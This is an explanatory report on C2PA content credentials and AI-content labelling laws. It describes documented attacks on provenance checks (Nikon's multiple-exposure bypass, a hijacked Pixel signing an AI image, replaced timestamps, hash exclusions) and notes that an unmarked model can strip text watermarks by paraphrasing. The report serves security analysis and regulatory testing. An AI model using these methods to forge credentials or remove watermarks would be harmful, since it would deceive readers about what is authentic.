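C2PA's specification covers whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering. By design, it does not cover whether the provenance information is "good" or "bad". A forger could display an AI-generated image of a flood on a large monitor and photograph the screen with the Pixel 10. The photograph would pass every check in the table, including the check that the source is a camera, because a camera did take it.

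Signing the picture earlier doesn't solve the problem of someone photographing a screen, because a sensor measures whatever light reaches it. Apple published the design of a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro, outside C2PA, that signs the image data at the sensor. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection to it.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* separately checks that the subject was three-dimensional rather than a flat image on a screen. As of December 2026, the service covers only still images. The check makes it harder to pass off a photograph of a monitor as a real scene, but someone could still block a drain and photograph the flood they caused. If the newspaper presents last year's flood as this morning's, the photograph's timestamp exposes the error.

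### What a missing credential shows

A picture may lack a credential because a forger made it, because the camera doesn't sign pictures, or because a website removed the manifest when someone uploaded the file. The more common the innocent explanations are, the less suspicious a reader should be of a missing credential.

Let *f* be the fraction of pictures that are fakes posing as photographs, and let *s* be the fraction of genuine photographs that reach the reader with a valid credential. If no fake carries a valid camera credential, the probability that a picture without one is fake is *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *s*)). The table assumes that 10% of pictures are fake.

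| Genuine photographs that arrive with a credential | Probability that a picture without one is fake |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 99% | 92% |

At 1%, a missing credential gives the reader almost no information. News media are near that level. Wondrasek cites a Reuters Institute figure that fewer than 1% of news images and videos carry C2PA data. Wider use of signing cameras wouldn't be enough to change this. If 99% of cameras signed their pictures but websites removed half the manifests, the figure in the right-hand column would be only 18%.

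C2PA uses what it calls a soft binding to help recover manifests that have been removed. The maker hides a watermark in the picture, or computes a fingerprint from its visible content, and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A validator product can then use the watermark or fingerprint to look up the missing manifest. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint can match near-duplicates, so it helps to find a manifest but doesn't prove that the picture is unaltered.

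Knowing which device took a picture helps the reader interpret a missing credential. The camera app on Google's Pixel 10 attaches a credential to every JPEG it takes, so if someone says a picture came straight from that app, a missing credential is a reason to ask for the original. According to Wondrasek, Samsung's Galaxy S25 attaches credentials only to pictures made or edited with generative AI, so an ordinary photograph from that phone never has one. Lynch and Hanna defend Google's approach, arguing that when only AI pictures carry labels, people tend to assume unlabelled pictures are free of AI.

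### Choosing what to record

The specification lets the maker choose most of the assertions. A camera app, for example, can record a precise location or none. C2PA's 2026 guide describes further options for AI-generated content, including the model, the degree of human oversight, the part of a picture that AI changed, and the prompt and reference images. More detail helps an investigator reconstruct how someone made a file, but a prompt can contain confidential information and a location can reveal where someone lives.

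C2PA's core specification doesn't attribute content to people or organisations, for privacy reasons according to its FAQs. Those who want credit can use an extension from the Creator Assertions Working Group, a separate standards group. The extension adds an optional identity assertion with its own signature. A news organisation can sign with its own certificate, while an individual can ask a platform to vouch for their social media accounts or website.

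The specification asks makers to let people opt in and allows later users to redact some sensitive information. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, doubts that these choices will remain available in practice, since a product could override both. For example, *Generative AI content transparency*, from Adobe, describes a transparency function in some of Adobe's business software that customers cannot disable. The Forum also notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech.

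A newspaper could redact the location of a source's home, but C2PA requires the new claim to declare that someone removed an assertion. The declaration stops an editor from quietly hiding inconvenient facts, but it also lets a hostile reader see that there was something to hide.

The World Privacy Forum warns that leaving out C2PA data altogether can itself lower trust in a picture. The table of probabilities shows why the loss of trust would grow as signing spreads. If 99% of genuine photographs arrived with credentials, readers would have good reason to doubt a picture from a protester who had switched them off for safety. For this reason, WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people film abuses, has argued that credentials should record how someone made a file without requiring them to reveal who they are.

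Leaving out a photographer's name doesn't always keep them anonymous. If a phone signs every picture with the same key, anyone can see that a picture posted anonymously and one posted under a real name came from the same phone. To prevent this, Google uses each key and certificate for only one picture. Its certificate authority checks the phone and the app without asking for a user account, and Google says it keeps no records, such as internet addresses, that could connect a certificate to a person.

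A tester can take two pictures with a Pixel 10 and confirm that their keys differ. Neither file shows whether Google honours its promise to keep no records, so confirming that would require inspecting Google's servers. InfoQ reports a similar concern about Apple's camera mode, which develops pictures on Apple's servers, so the photographer's anonymity depends on how Apple runs those servers.

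## Finding out where conforming content credentials fail

Since August 2025, researchers and photographers have obtained valid signatures on pictures that no camera took, changed the dates and places attached to real photographs, and found validator products that give conflicting results for the same file. They used gaps in C2PA's specification, a mistake in a camera and a weakness in the phones that run a camera app, without breaking the cryptography.

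### Five goals for a provenance system

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined version 2.2 of the specification, version 0.1 of the conformance programme and several validator products. The team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, where Neal Krawetz had published a long list of C2PA's flaws in June 2025. They judged the system against five goals:

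| Goal | What it requires | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with a credential | Someone signs with a stolen key whose certificate the issuer has revoked |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the bytes the hash covers | The same |
| Timestamp agreement | Generator and validator agree on the timestamp | Someone replaces the timestamp |
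| Validator consistency | Validators with the same specification version and trust lists reach the same verdict | The specification leaves out information and allows too much choice |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any part of the file | Someone edits bytes the hash leaves out |

C2PA claims only the first two goals. The researchers added the other three because they consider them essential to any provenance system, so a failure on those three is a limit of C2PA's scope and doesn't contradict its claims. Their attack on the first two requires a compromised signing key.

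In part of the analysis, the researchers formally model the messages that each honest party sends and receives, and assume that an attacker can intercept and alter anything in between. A program called CPSA then searches for every essentially different way the exchange can go. Unlike a conformance test, which tries selected inputs, this search covers every run the model allows, but it can't find faults that the model leaves out. Using it, the researchers found that a generator product and a validator product can end up with different timestamps for the same signature.

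### Dates and places that an attacker can change

The timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so an attacker can replace it and validator products will show the new date without a warning. An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the current time, so this attack can make a photograph look newer but not older. Someone could pass off a photograph of last month's flood as one taken this morning if the camera's certificate is still valid and the signed assertions don't give the date. Golaszewski and colleagues propose recording the timestamp in an assertion, which the signature would cover.

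The location can be even easier to change. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores it in bytes that the hash leaves out, which C2PA allows so that people can remove private details later. The researchers changed the location in a photo from the phone, and Proofmode Verify, a conforming validator product, displayed the false location. Readers therefore can't treat such a location as signed by the camera app. The researchers would instead handle removals with additional signatures, so that the whole file stays protected.

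Some genuine files also fail validation. The Arizona Secretary of State signed an image in a C2PA pilot programme, and validator products accepted it in January 2025 but rejected it a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

The team also criticises the conformance programme for certifying products without technical review. C2PA does not examine a product's operation or source code, and it sets no security requirements for validator products. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the team's suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the team's concerns.

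### A revoked certificate that still passed

C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. In the only method it allows, the validator product queries the issuer's server about a particular certificate, and that query can reveal which picture someone is examining. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer a method that C2PA forbids, in which the validator product downloads a list of all revoked certificates and searches it privately.

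A Nikon camera soon showed why the check matters. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware 2.00 for its Z6 III, which added a C2PA signing service, technically still in beta, aimed mainly at news organisations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. On 3 September, the photographer Adam Horshack reported a way round it in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

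The fault was in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which blends two exposures into one picture. The first can be an existing file on the memory card, and the camera didn't check where that file came from. For the first exposure, Horshack used a photograph from a second Z6 III that had no signing certificate. The second was a black frame, taken on the signing camera with the lens cap on. The camera signed the result and the Content Authenticity Initiative's website accepted it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025).

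Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. The suspension stopped new users from installing certificates, but existing users could keep signing images if they didn't connect their cameras to Nikon's cloud service. Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed image was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen.

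Nikon then emailed users to say that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service, and that the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve "as proof of provenance". Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces the email in full, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) dates it to late in the week before 22 September.

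Nikon almost certainly revoked the certificate in September 2025, not in November as Golaszewski and colleagues state. By 22 September, Horshack's pictures were already failing when a validator product checked for revocation. The researchers' own summary, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a test made more than six months after the revocation, which would be impossible with a November date.

Most validator products didn't check for revocation unless the user told them to. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, a widely used validator, to make the check its default. In the later test by Golaszewski and colleagues, Adobe's Inspect website still reported the signature on the AI picture as valid, while another conforming product, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation, so someone who tried both would not have known which result to trust. Nikon had not restored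 the service by early 2026, according to Wondrasek.

### A Level 2 camera app signs a picture it never took

The Pixel Camera app has C2PA's highest assurance level, but *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated image with a valid credential from the app. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify website showed the image as an unedited photograph from the app. Buchanan also posted a video that no camera had captured, and YouTube described it as "captured with a camera".

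If an attacker takes control of a running phone through a security flaw, the phone's evidence about its startup and security updates stays the same, so Google keeps issuing certificates. The key stays secret inside the phone's security chip, but the attacker doesn't need to know it, because the chip will sign whatever the phone sends. The credentials fail here because an approved startup record doesn't show that the phone is still under its maker's control.

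Buchanan first took control of the phone by attacking its hardware. By publication in August 2026, a software flaw also affected fully updated Pixel phones. Google can fix software flaws, although governments and forensic companies may hold unreported ones. Hardware attacks are harder to prevent with an update, but a Samsung update stopped one that Buchanan had tried.

Buchanan says the companies concerned had at least 90 days' notice. YouTube's "captured with a camera" description disappeared from the video on the day of publication, apparently because Google removed it. Neither Google nor C2PA seems to have replied publicly to the demonstration.

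A week later, Google Messages began to show credentials. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, cautions that credentials show a file's history, not whether the file is real, and Google gives the same warning for its Photos app. But the warning doesn't cover Buchanan's image, because the history in its credentials was false.

Revoking certificates would also be harder for Google than it was for Nikon. The Pixel Camera app uses each certificate for only one picture, so revoking the certificate on one forgery would leave other forgeries from the same phone valid. Revoking all of the app's certificates would invalidate the credentials on millions of genuine photographs.

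The credential may still deter casual forgers, since few people will compromise a phone to fake a holiday picture. However, one person with a compromised phone could sign pictures for thousands of customers. The forgers with the most money and patience are also likely to choose subjects such as elections and wars, where a false credential does the most harm.

C2PA lets a product leave some of a file's bytes out of its hash, and in October Buchanan used control of the signing process to exploit this (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket hours before a draw and created a credential whose hash left out the entire file, so the app's key and the time-stamping authority had in effect signed an empty file. After the draw, Buchanan edited the winning numbers into the picture, and none of the validator products Buchanan could find reported anything unusual.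 This method makes a new picture look old, which is the reverse of what replacing a timestamp does.

A validator product could easily reject a file whose hash covers nothing. Smaller exclusions are harder to judge, because excluding a few bytes may be harmless in one place but let someone change the whole picture in another. C2PA can't ban them either. A PNG file, for example, contains checksums that the generator product has to correct after adding the signature, so the hash can't cover them. Buchanan suggests that the specification list the parts of each file format that a product may exclude, and require validator products to enforce the list.

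### When the credential and the watermark disagree

A credential can also mislead even when no device is faulty. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and hid a watermark in each. They signed some copies with a credential that declared the AI origin, and others with one that recorded only an edit in a photo editor. Both kinds of credential were valid.

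A validator product presents a picture with the second credential as a person's work, while a watermark detector flags it as AI output. Each tool works correctly, but neither uses the other's result. C2PA does not require signers to declare that AI made a picture. The actions assertion should show that the program opened an existing file, but not who or what made that file.

The researchers propose running both checks and comparing the results. Their procedure sorted all 3,500 test files correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The watermark holds 256 bits, and the detector reports a watermark if at least 75% of them match. An unmarked picture would match about half by chance. If the bits are independent, fewer than one unmarked picture in a trillion would reach 75%, so the comparison should work well as long as the watermark survives.

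The perfect score is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks. The researchers did not try to remove the watermarks, although they cite a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of them. The procedure cannot distinguish a picture with a valid credential and no watermark from an honest photograph. All 3,500 files also came from 500 pictures, so there were only 500 independent trials, for which the 3/*n* formula supports an error rate below 0.6% for similar pictures and the same kinds of processing.

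The team signed the files with its own certificates, which are not on C2PA's trust list, so a validator product that used the list would not have recognised the signer. A forger who wanted a recognised signature would need an approved editing program that signs pictures without establishing where they came from.

### Combinations that give high confidence

Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, has studied how to combine the two methods from the start. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026) defines high-confidence validation as the ability to verify claims about a file's origin and changes with certainty, under defined conditions. It recommends signing a manifest in a highly secure environment and using a watermark as the soft binding, so that a validator product can recover the manifest if a website strips it.

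| Evidence | High confidence? |
|---|---|
| A valid manifest, signed in a highly secure environment | Yes |
| A watermark that leads to such a manifest | Yes |
| A manifest signed by a conventional camera with no network connection | No |
| A fingerprint that matches a known picture | No, but it can help a forensic investigator |

Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. For example, someone could use an AI tool to change a few pixels in the corner of a genuine photograph of a massacre. The new credential would truthfully record the use of AI, and people might then dismiss the whole photograph. The researchers therefore want validator products to show where in the picture each edit occurred. They also recommend showing the public only high-confidence results by default, and keeping weaker evidence for investigators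 who know how to interpret it.

Their proposed solution for cameras is a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's hardware. Buchanan's demonstration seven months later suggests that the enclave has to protect more than the key. The Pixel's chip protected the key but could not verify that the picture came from the sensor. Apple's camera mode, which according to InfoQ signs the image data at the sensor, gives an attacker who controls the phone's software less opportunity to substitute another picture.

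### Which failures a better test would catch

The failures fall into four kinds, and a better conformance test would directly catch only one of them:

| Kind of failure | Example | Would a better conformance test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is wrong | Validator products may skip the revocation check | Only after C2PA changes the rule |
| The product departs from the specification | Nikon's camera signs a picture from another camera as its own | Yes, if the tester tries that mode |
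| The platform beneath is compromised | A hijacked Pixel phone has an AI picture signed | No |
| The reader misunderstands | A reader takes a valid credential as proof that a picture is real | No |

A validator that accepts a revoked certificate can pass every test based on the current specification, because the specification doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Writing tests can still expose such gaps. If a tester gives the same file to two conforming products and gets opposite verdicts, either one of them has a bug or the specification doesn't determine the correct verdict. Once C2PA makes the revocation check compulsory, a tester can give the product a file signed with a revoked certificate and require it to report the revocation. A similar test could use a file whose hash leaves out part of the picture.

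Nikon's mistake was the kind that conformance tests are designed to find. The tester would give the camera an image file it hadn't taken, then check that it either refused to sign the result or recorded the file's outside origin. The difficult part is remembering to test multiple-exposure mode. A list from the maker of every way a stored file can become a signed picture would help, as would examining the source code, which the programme didn't require.

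Testing the Pixel app's normal behaviour would not have found its weakness, because the app signs what the camera sees when the phone is under Google's control. Finding the weakness takes a security team that attacks the phone itself, and the team's result can become outdated when someone discovers a new flaw. C2PA could then lower the assurance level of affected phones, as Young and colleagues imply when they ask that certificates accurately represent a device's security.

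Misunderstandings depend on what people see and expect. A test can confirm that a validator product displays certain words, but finding out what people conclude from them requires a user study. The industry has contributed to the confusion, and Golaszewski and colleagues cite an Adobe promotional video among the materials that overstate what C2PA delivers.

### Tamper evidence and truth

C2PA's defence is that it promises evidence of tampering, not proof of truth. The guiding principles quoted in its specification rule out value judgements. Golaszewski and colleagues accept that C2PA did not design the system to establish whether a picture shows a real event. This defence fairly answers complaints about staged scenes and photographed screens. It also largely answers Nemecek and colleagues, since a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer left nothing out.

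It doesn't answer the complaints about replaced timestamps, changed locations or the lottery ticket. In each case, someone altered a file after a product had signed it, and validator products gave no warning. A reader who sees a location beside a valid signature has no reason to suspect that the signature doesn't cover it, even though C2PA can reply that its specification openly excludes some bytes from protection.

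Buchanan's AI image is harder to classify. Nobody altered it after signing, so the tamper evidence worked as designed. But C2PA had given the app its highest grade for signing security, and someone who relied on that grade had more reason to be misled than someone who ignored credentials.

Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. A picture editor who has to use a credential anyway can reduce the risk by turning on the revocation check, checking which bytes the hash excludes, and asking the photographer for the original file. These steps would have exposed the pug and the lottery ticket, but not the AI image from the hijacked phone.

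## Writing a duty to label AI-generated content so that compliance can be checked

Several governments now require AI-generated pictures to be declared as such, although C2PA doesn't require this of signers. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A tester can check within seconds whether a file contains signed metadata, but can't determine whether a mark is robust until someone specifies which edits it must survive, and how often.

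### Duties, dates and penalties

Article 50 requires providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, to mark its output and supply a means of detection. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes and on text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) explains that a provider's hidden mark can't replace the label on a deepfake, because people would need a tool to find it. *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, an article by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, argues that the same should hold for text.

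| Law | Who must act | Main duty | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Providers | Mark pictures, sound, video and text, and make the marks detectable | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Deployers | Label deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 | The same |
| China, labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | Generation services and online platforms | Add visible labels and metadata; platforms check uploads for them | 1 September 2025 | Set by other laws |
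| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in pictures, video and sound, and offer a free detector | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
| India, 2026 amendment to the IT Rules | Online intermediaries | Label synthetic pictures, video and sound prominently and add metadata | 20 February 2026 | Loss of immunity for users' content |
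| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses | Tell users in advance, and label generated output | 22 January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

The later EU date comes from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* describes as formally adopted. The package postponed only the marking duty in Article 50, and only for older systems, so that duty has applied to every system in scope since 2 December 2026. Deployers got no extra time. They don't have to label a deepfake made before 2 August, but they must label a text written before that date and published after it.

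California's legislators also postponed their Act from January to August 2026, and Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, confirms that it came into force on 2 August. The Act's duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027, and those for camera makers begin a year later.

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) turns Article 50 into more detailed commitments. The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance and reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signing isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods to the authorities.

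### Which clauses support a verdict

Legislators can make a labelling duty easy to test by specifying measurements. China's standard requires label text on a picture to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side, and a label at the start of a video to last at least two seconds. It also names the metadata field that records AI origin. India's draft rules of October 2025 would have made a visual label cover at least 10% of the picture. The final rules require a "prominent" label instead, so two inspectors can disagree about the same picture. But a label covering a fixed percentage can spoil a small picture, and a pale grey one can meet the requirement and still go unnoticed.

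The EU code uses "will" for binding measures, much as internet standards use MUST, and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. Its binding measures still differ widely in how a tester can decide them:

| Requirement in Article 50 or the code | How a tester can decide |
|---|---|
| A file that supports metadata carries a signed record of its AI origin | Pass or fail |
| The provider offers a detector for each kind of mark it uses | Pass or fail |
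| The icon shows the capital letters "AI", equal in height | Pass or fail |
| The label is visible at first exposure, without a click | Pass or fail, once the rule names the screens and a minimum time |
| Text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) carries a watermark | By measuring how often the detector finds it |
| The marks are "reliable" and "robust" | By measuring error rates, once someone sets a threshold |
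| The marks and detector are "effective" | By finding out whether users understand the results |
| The content is a deepfake | By judgement |
| The work is "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional | By judgement |
| A person has reviewed the text before publication | Partly |

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake. An advertisement that puts a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape isn't one either, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car. If AI makes the car look better than it is, the picture may be a deepfake, even if nobody meant to deceive. Garina (2026), in *The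 EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects legal uncertainty over such cases to last until authorities start to enforce the rules.

A company can avoid most of these judgements by adopting a stricter rule that it can test. For example, it could label every picture its image generator produces. Some harmless cartoons would then carry a label, but an inspector could determine whether the company had complied by comparing the published pictures with the generator's log.

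The artistic exception changes where the label goes. A film with a digitally recreated actor still needs a disclosure, but the studio can put it in the credits, and a gallery can print its disclosure on the ticket. A tester can check that the disclosure is there, but someone still has to judge whether the work qualifies for the exception. The Commission holds that a work that is both informative and creative needs the standard label.

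Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission considers a superficial grammar check insufficient. Signatories to the code without existing editorial procedures must write a review policy and publish contact details for whoever is responsible. An inspector can check for both, but the code doesn't require a record of each review, so the inspector can't tell whether anyone read a particular article. A publisher's contract could require a record of the reviewer's name, the time and the changes made, although this wouldn't show how carefully the reviewer read.

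### What each kind of mark survives

Bontcheva and colleagues require two layers of marking for most content because no single technique yet meets all four of the law's requirements. Signed metadata, such as a content credential, follows a common standard that many tools can read, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but usually only the provider's own detector can find it.

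| Kind of mark | What it survives | How it is commonly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Copying the whole file | Screenshots, format conversion, re-saving |
| Watermark in a picture or sound | Compression and moderate cropping, if well designed | Heavy editing, or regeneration by another AI model |
| Watermark in text | Copying and pasting, light editing | Thorough rewriting, or mixing with other text |
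| Fingerprint or log held by the provider | Removal of every mark from the file | Changes too large for a match, or no record at the provider |

Suppose half of all pictures lose their metadata on the way to the reader and a tenth lose their watermark. If the losses were unrelated, one picture in twenty would lose both. In practice, more would lose both, because a website that strips metadata may also compress the picture heavily enough to remove the watermark.

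The code allows a single layer in two cases. Free-form text, such as a chat reply, has nowhere to put metadata, so it needs only a watermark, although text in a PDF or a Word document needs both. A closed product, such as a car's navigation system, can rely on one layer if its output can't leave the device. Fingerprints and logs are optional and can't satisfy the code alone. They also require the provider to keep information about what people generated, which makes privacy harder to protect.

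Watermarking text is harder than watermarking pictures because text has fewer details to vary. A language model normally uses a random number to choose each word from several candidates. A text watermark replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method from a family that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

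In a simplified example of detection, "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely as the next word. The program uses the key to give each word a number between 0 and 1, then picks the word with the higher number. Each word still has an even chance, so the reader notices nothing. But the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, while the numbers for words chosen without the key average 1/2. The detector recomputes the numbers for the whole text and averages them. The chance that unmarked text averages 2/3 or more is about 3% over ten such choices and less than one in ten million over 100.

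Short passages give weak evidence of whether AI generated them, and so do passages that leave the model little choice of words, such as computer programs and statements of fact. The code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens. It also lets providers limit their text detectors to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until the results become more reliable.

### How text marking began

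Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* calls Anthropic the first major AI laboratory to implement the EU's requirement. Google was already watermarking most of its AI-generated text, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. OpenAI told users that it planned to extend its marks to text but gave no date.

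Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. The company has since added marks to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six of these models whose text watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Anyone can check a file for Claude's content credential, but only approved organisations can use the text detector.

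The watermark covers more than the law requires. The Commission's guidelines treat AI translation as standard editing, which needs no mark, but a translation by Claude carries one because Claude chose every word. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) makes a similar complaint about grammar corrections. Anthropic replies that a few corrections may be too few for the detector to pick up. Finding the watermark therefore doesn't show that someone had a legal duty to label the text.

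### A test plan with numbers

The EU code sets no pass threshold for reliability or robustness. Until the EU's AI Office endorses common benchmarks, signatories test their marks against their own, so two companies could report success by very different standards. A buyer or regulator who wants comparable results has to supply the numbers. A broadcaster buying an image generator might write these into the contract:

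| What the tester checks | Sample | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | One picture for each file type and export route | Every file has a valid record of its AI origin |
| Watermark after each listed edit | 300 marked pictures per edit | The detector finds at least 279 |
| False alarms | 30,000 pictures made without AI | The detector flags none |
| Visible label | Every page layout, on a phone and a computer | The icon appears with the picture, without a click |

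The threshold of 279 allows 21 misses. A generator whose watermark fails 10% of the time after a given edit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test for that edit, so a pass is good evidence that the failure rate is below 10%. A generator with a 5% failure rate passes about 95% of the time, but if the contract lists ten edits and the results are independent, it has only about a 60% chance of passing all ten. The maker therefore needs a failure rate well below 5% to pass reliably.

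The contract also has to specify how strong each edit is. Bontcheva and colleagues list compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, printing and scanning, and filming a screen, but cropping could remove a thin border or most of the picture. The broadcaster could specify a crop that keeps 75% of the width, compression to a stated quality, and a screenshot on a named phone. For text, the code's list includes word substitution, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. A word substitution test could replace one word in ten.

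The pictures should come from 300 different prompts that resemble the broadcaster's work. The tester should strip the metadata before checking the watermark. The code's standard applies to the layers together, so surviving metadata could hide a weak watermark. The tester should also try every setting a customer can change, because of the weakness in Anthropic's older models.

Resistance to deliberate attacks needs a separate test. The code requires signatories to assess whether someone could remove a mark or copy it onto other content, but a success rate over a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how the mark would withstand a new one. A security team can instead report how long each successful attack took and what equipment it needed.

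### Why false alarms decide whether a detector is useful

The plan's largest sample is the one for false alarms, because most material that people check may be human-made. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made articles and wrongly flags 1% of those written by people. An editor runs it on 10,000 articles, of which 100 are AI-made. The detector flags 90 of the AI-made articles and 99 of the 9,900 written by people, so fewer than half of its flags are correct.

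| Share of material made by AI | Flags that are right, with 1% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 48% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 90% |

A requirement that states only the share of AI material a detector must catch is incomplete, because a company could meet it by flagging almost everything. Under the 3/*n* formula, a detector must flag none of 30,000 unmarked items to support a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. A test on 300 items with no flags would support only a rate below 1%, which is too high for a university that checks thousands of honest essays.

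A detector can mislead people even when its result is correct. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office might write a release itself and use Claude only to tidy or translate it. The detector would correctly indicate that Claude processed the text, but a journalist might conclude that Claude wrote it. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish writing from heavy editing. The requirement should therefore specify how results are worded, for example "Claude probably processed some of this text" instead of "AI-generated".

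### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of mandatory marking argue that people can no longer reliably recognise AI-made content, and that the company generating it is best placed to mark it. Platforms can then read the marks and display labels automatically. A mandate also helps protect companies that would mark their output anyway, because their competitors must do the same. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark text after almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said watermarking would make them use it less.

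Some writers object to the watermark itself. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) opposes letting a hidden pattern influence the choice of words. Anthropic cites a test in which Google DeepMind served watermarked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in their ratings. The test is good evidence about quality across many answers, but it doesn't settle whether a writer should have the right to refuse the watermark.

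Free-expression critics worry more about the people behind the content. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, argues that a mark showing only that someone used AI puts a non-native speaker who wanted help with English in the same category as a fraudster. Masnick also relays a warning from WITNESS, which supports transparency rules and took part in drafting the EU code. In its example, a filmmaker anonymously sends a press freedom group a clip of managers confronting workers, but her editing software has attached her name to the file by default.

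Neither the EU's marking duty nor Claude's watermark requires the creator's name. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers shouldn't process information about who created the content in order to mark it. The risk of identifying users is greater where a government requires the same technology to record identity. WITNESS notes that this would need no change to C2PA's specification. A legislator can reduce the risk by listing the permitted metadata fields and banning all others. A tester can then create files from two accounts and check that no field identifies the user. Checking a hidden watermark for the same information requires the provider's help.

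The most practical objection is that people who want to deceive will use unmarked models. Digital media researcher T. J. Thomson told Information Age that he expects technically skilled users to do this or to edit out the marks. Raschka explains in *Claude text watermarking* that a second, unmarked model can remove a text's watermark by rephrasing it, though this may lower the text's quality. Article 50 covers open-source AI systems, but not a model released on its own as a component. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

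This objection holds for determined forgers, and it limits what a good test result means. If only half of the AI-made material in circulation comes from models that mark it, a detector that catches 90% of marked items finds 45% of the total. But many people who publish AI-made content, such as advertisers and press offices, have no reason to hide it, and a mandate can make their content identifiable at little cost. California will also try to reduce the supply of systems that don't mark their output. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer generative AI systems for download may not knowingly host any that lack the required disclosures, although copies already downloaded will keep working.

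## Measuring whether labels reach people and change what they believe

A generator can mark every picture it makes and pass a strict test, yet the people who see those pictures may never learn that AI made them. Checking whether they do takes a field audit and an experiment. In the audit, someone posts AI-made files on real platforms and counts the labels that appear. The experiment compares what people believe with and without a label.

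### Posting AI-made files and counting the labels

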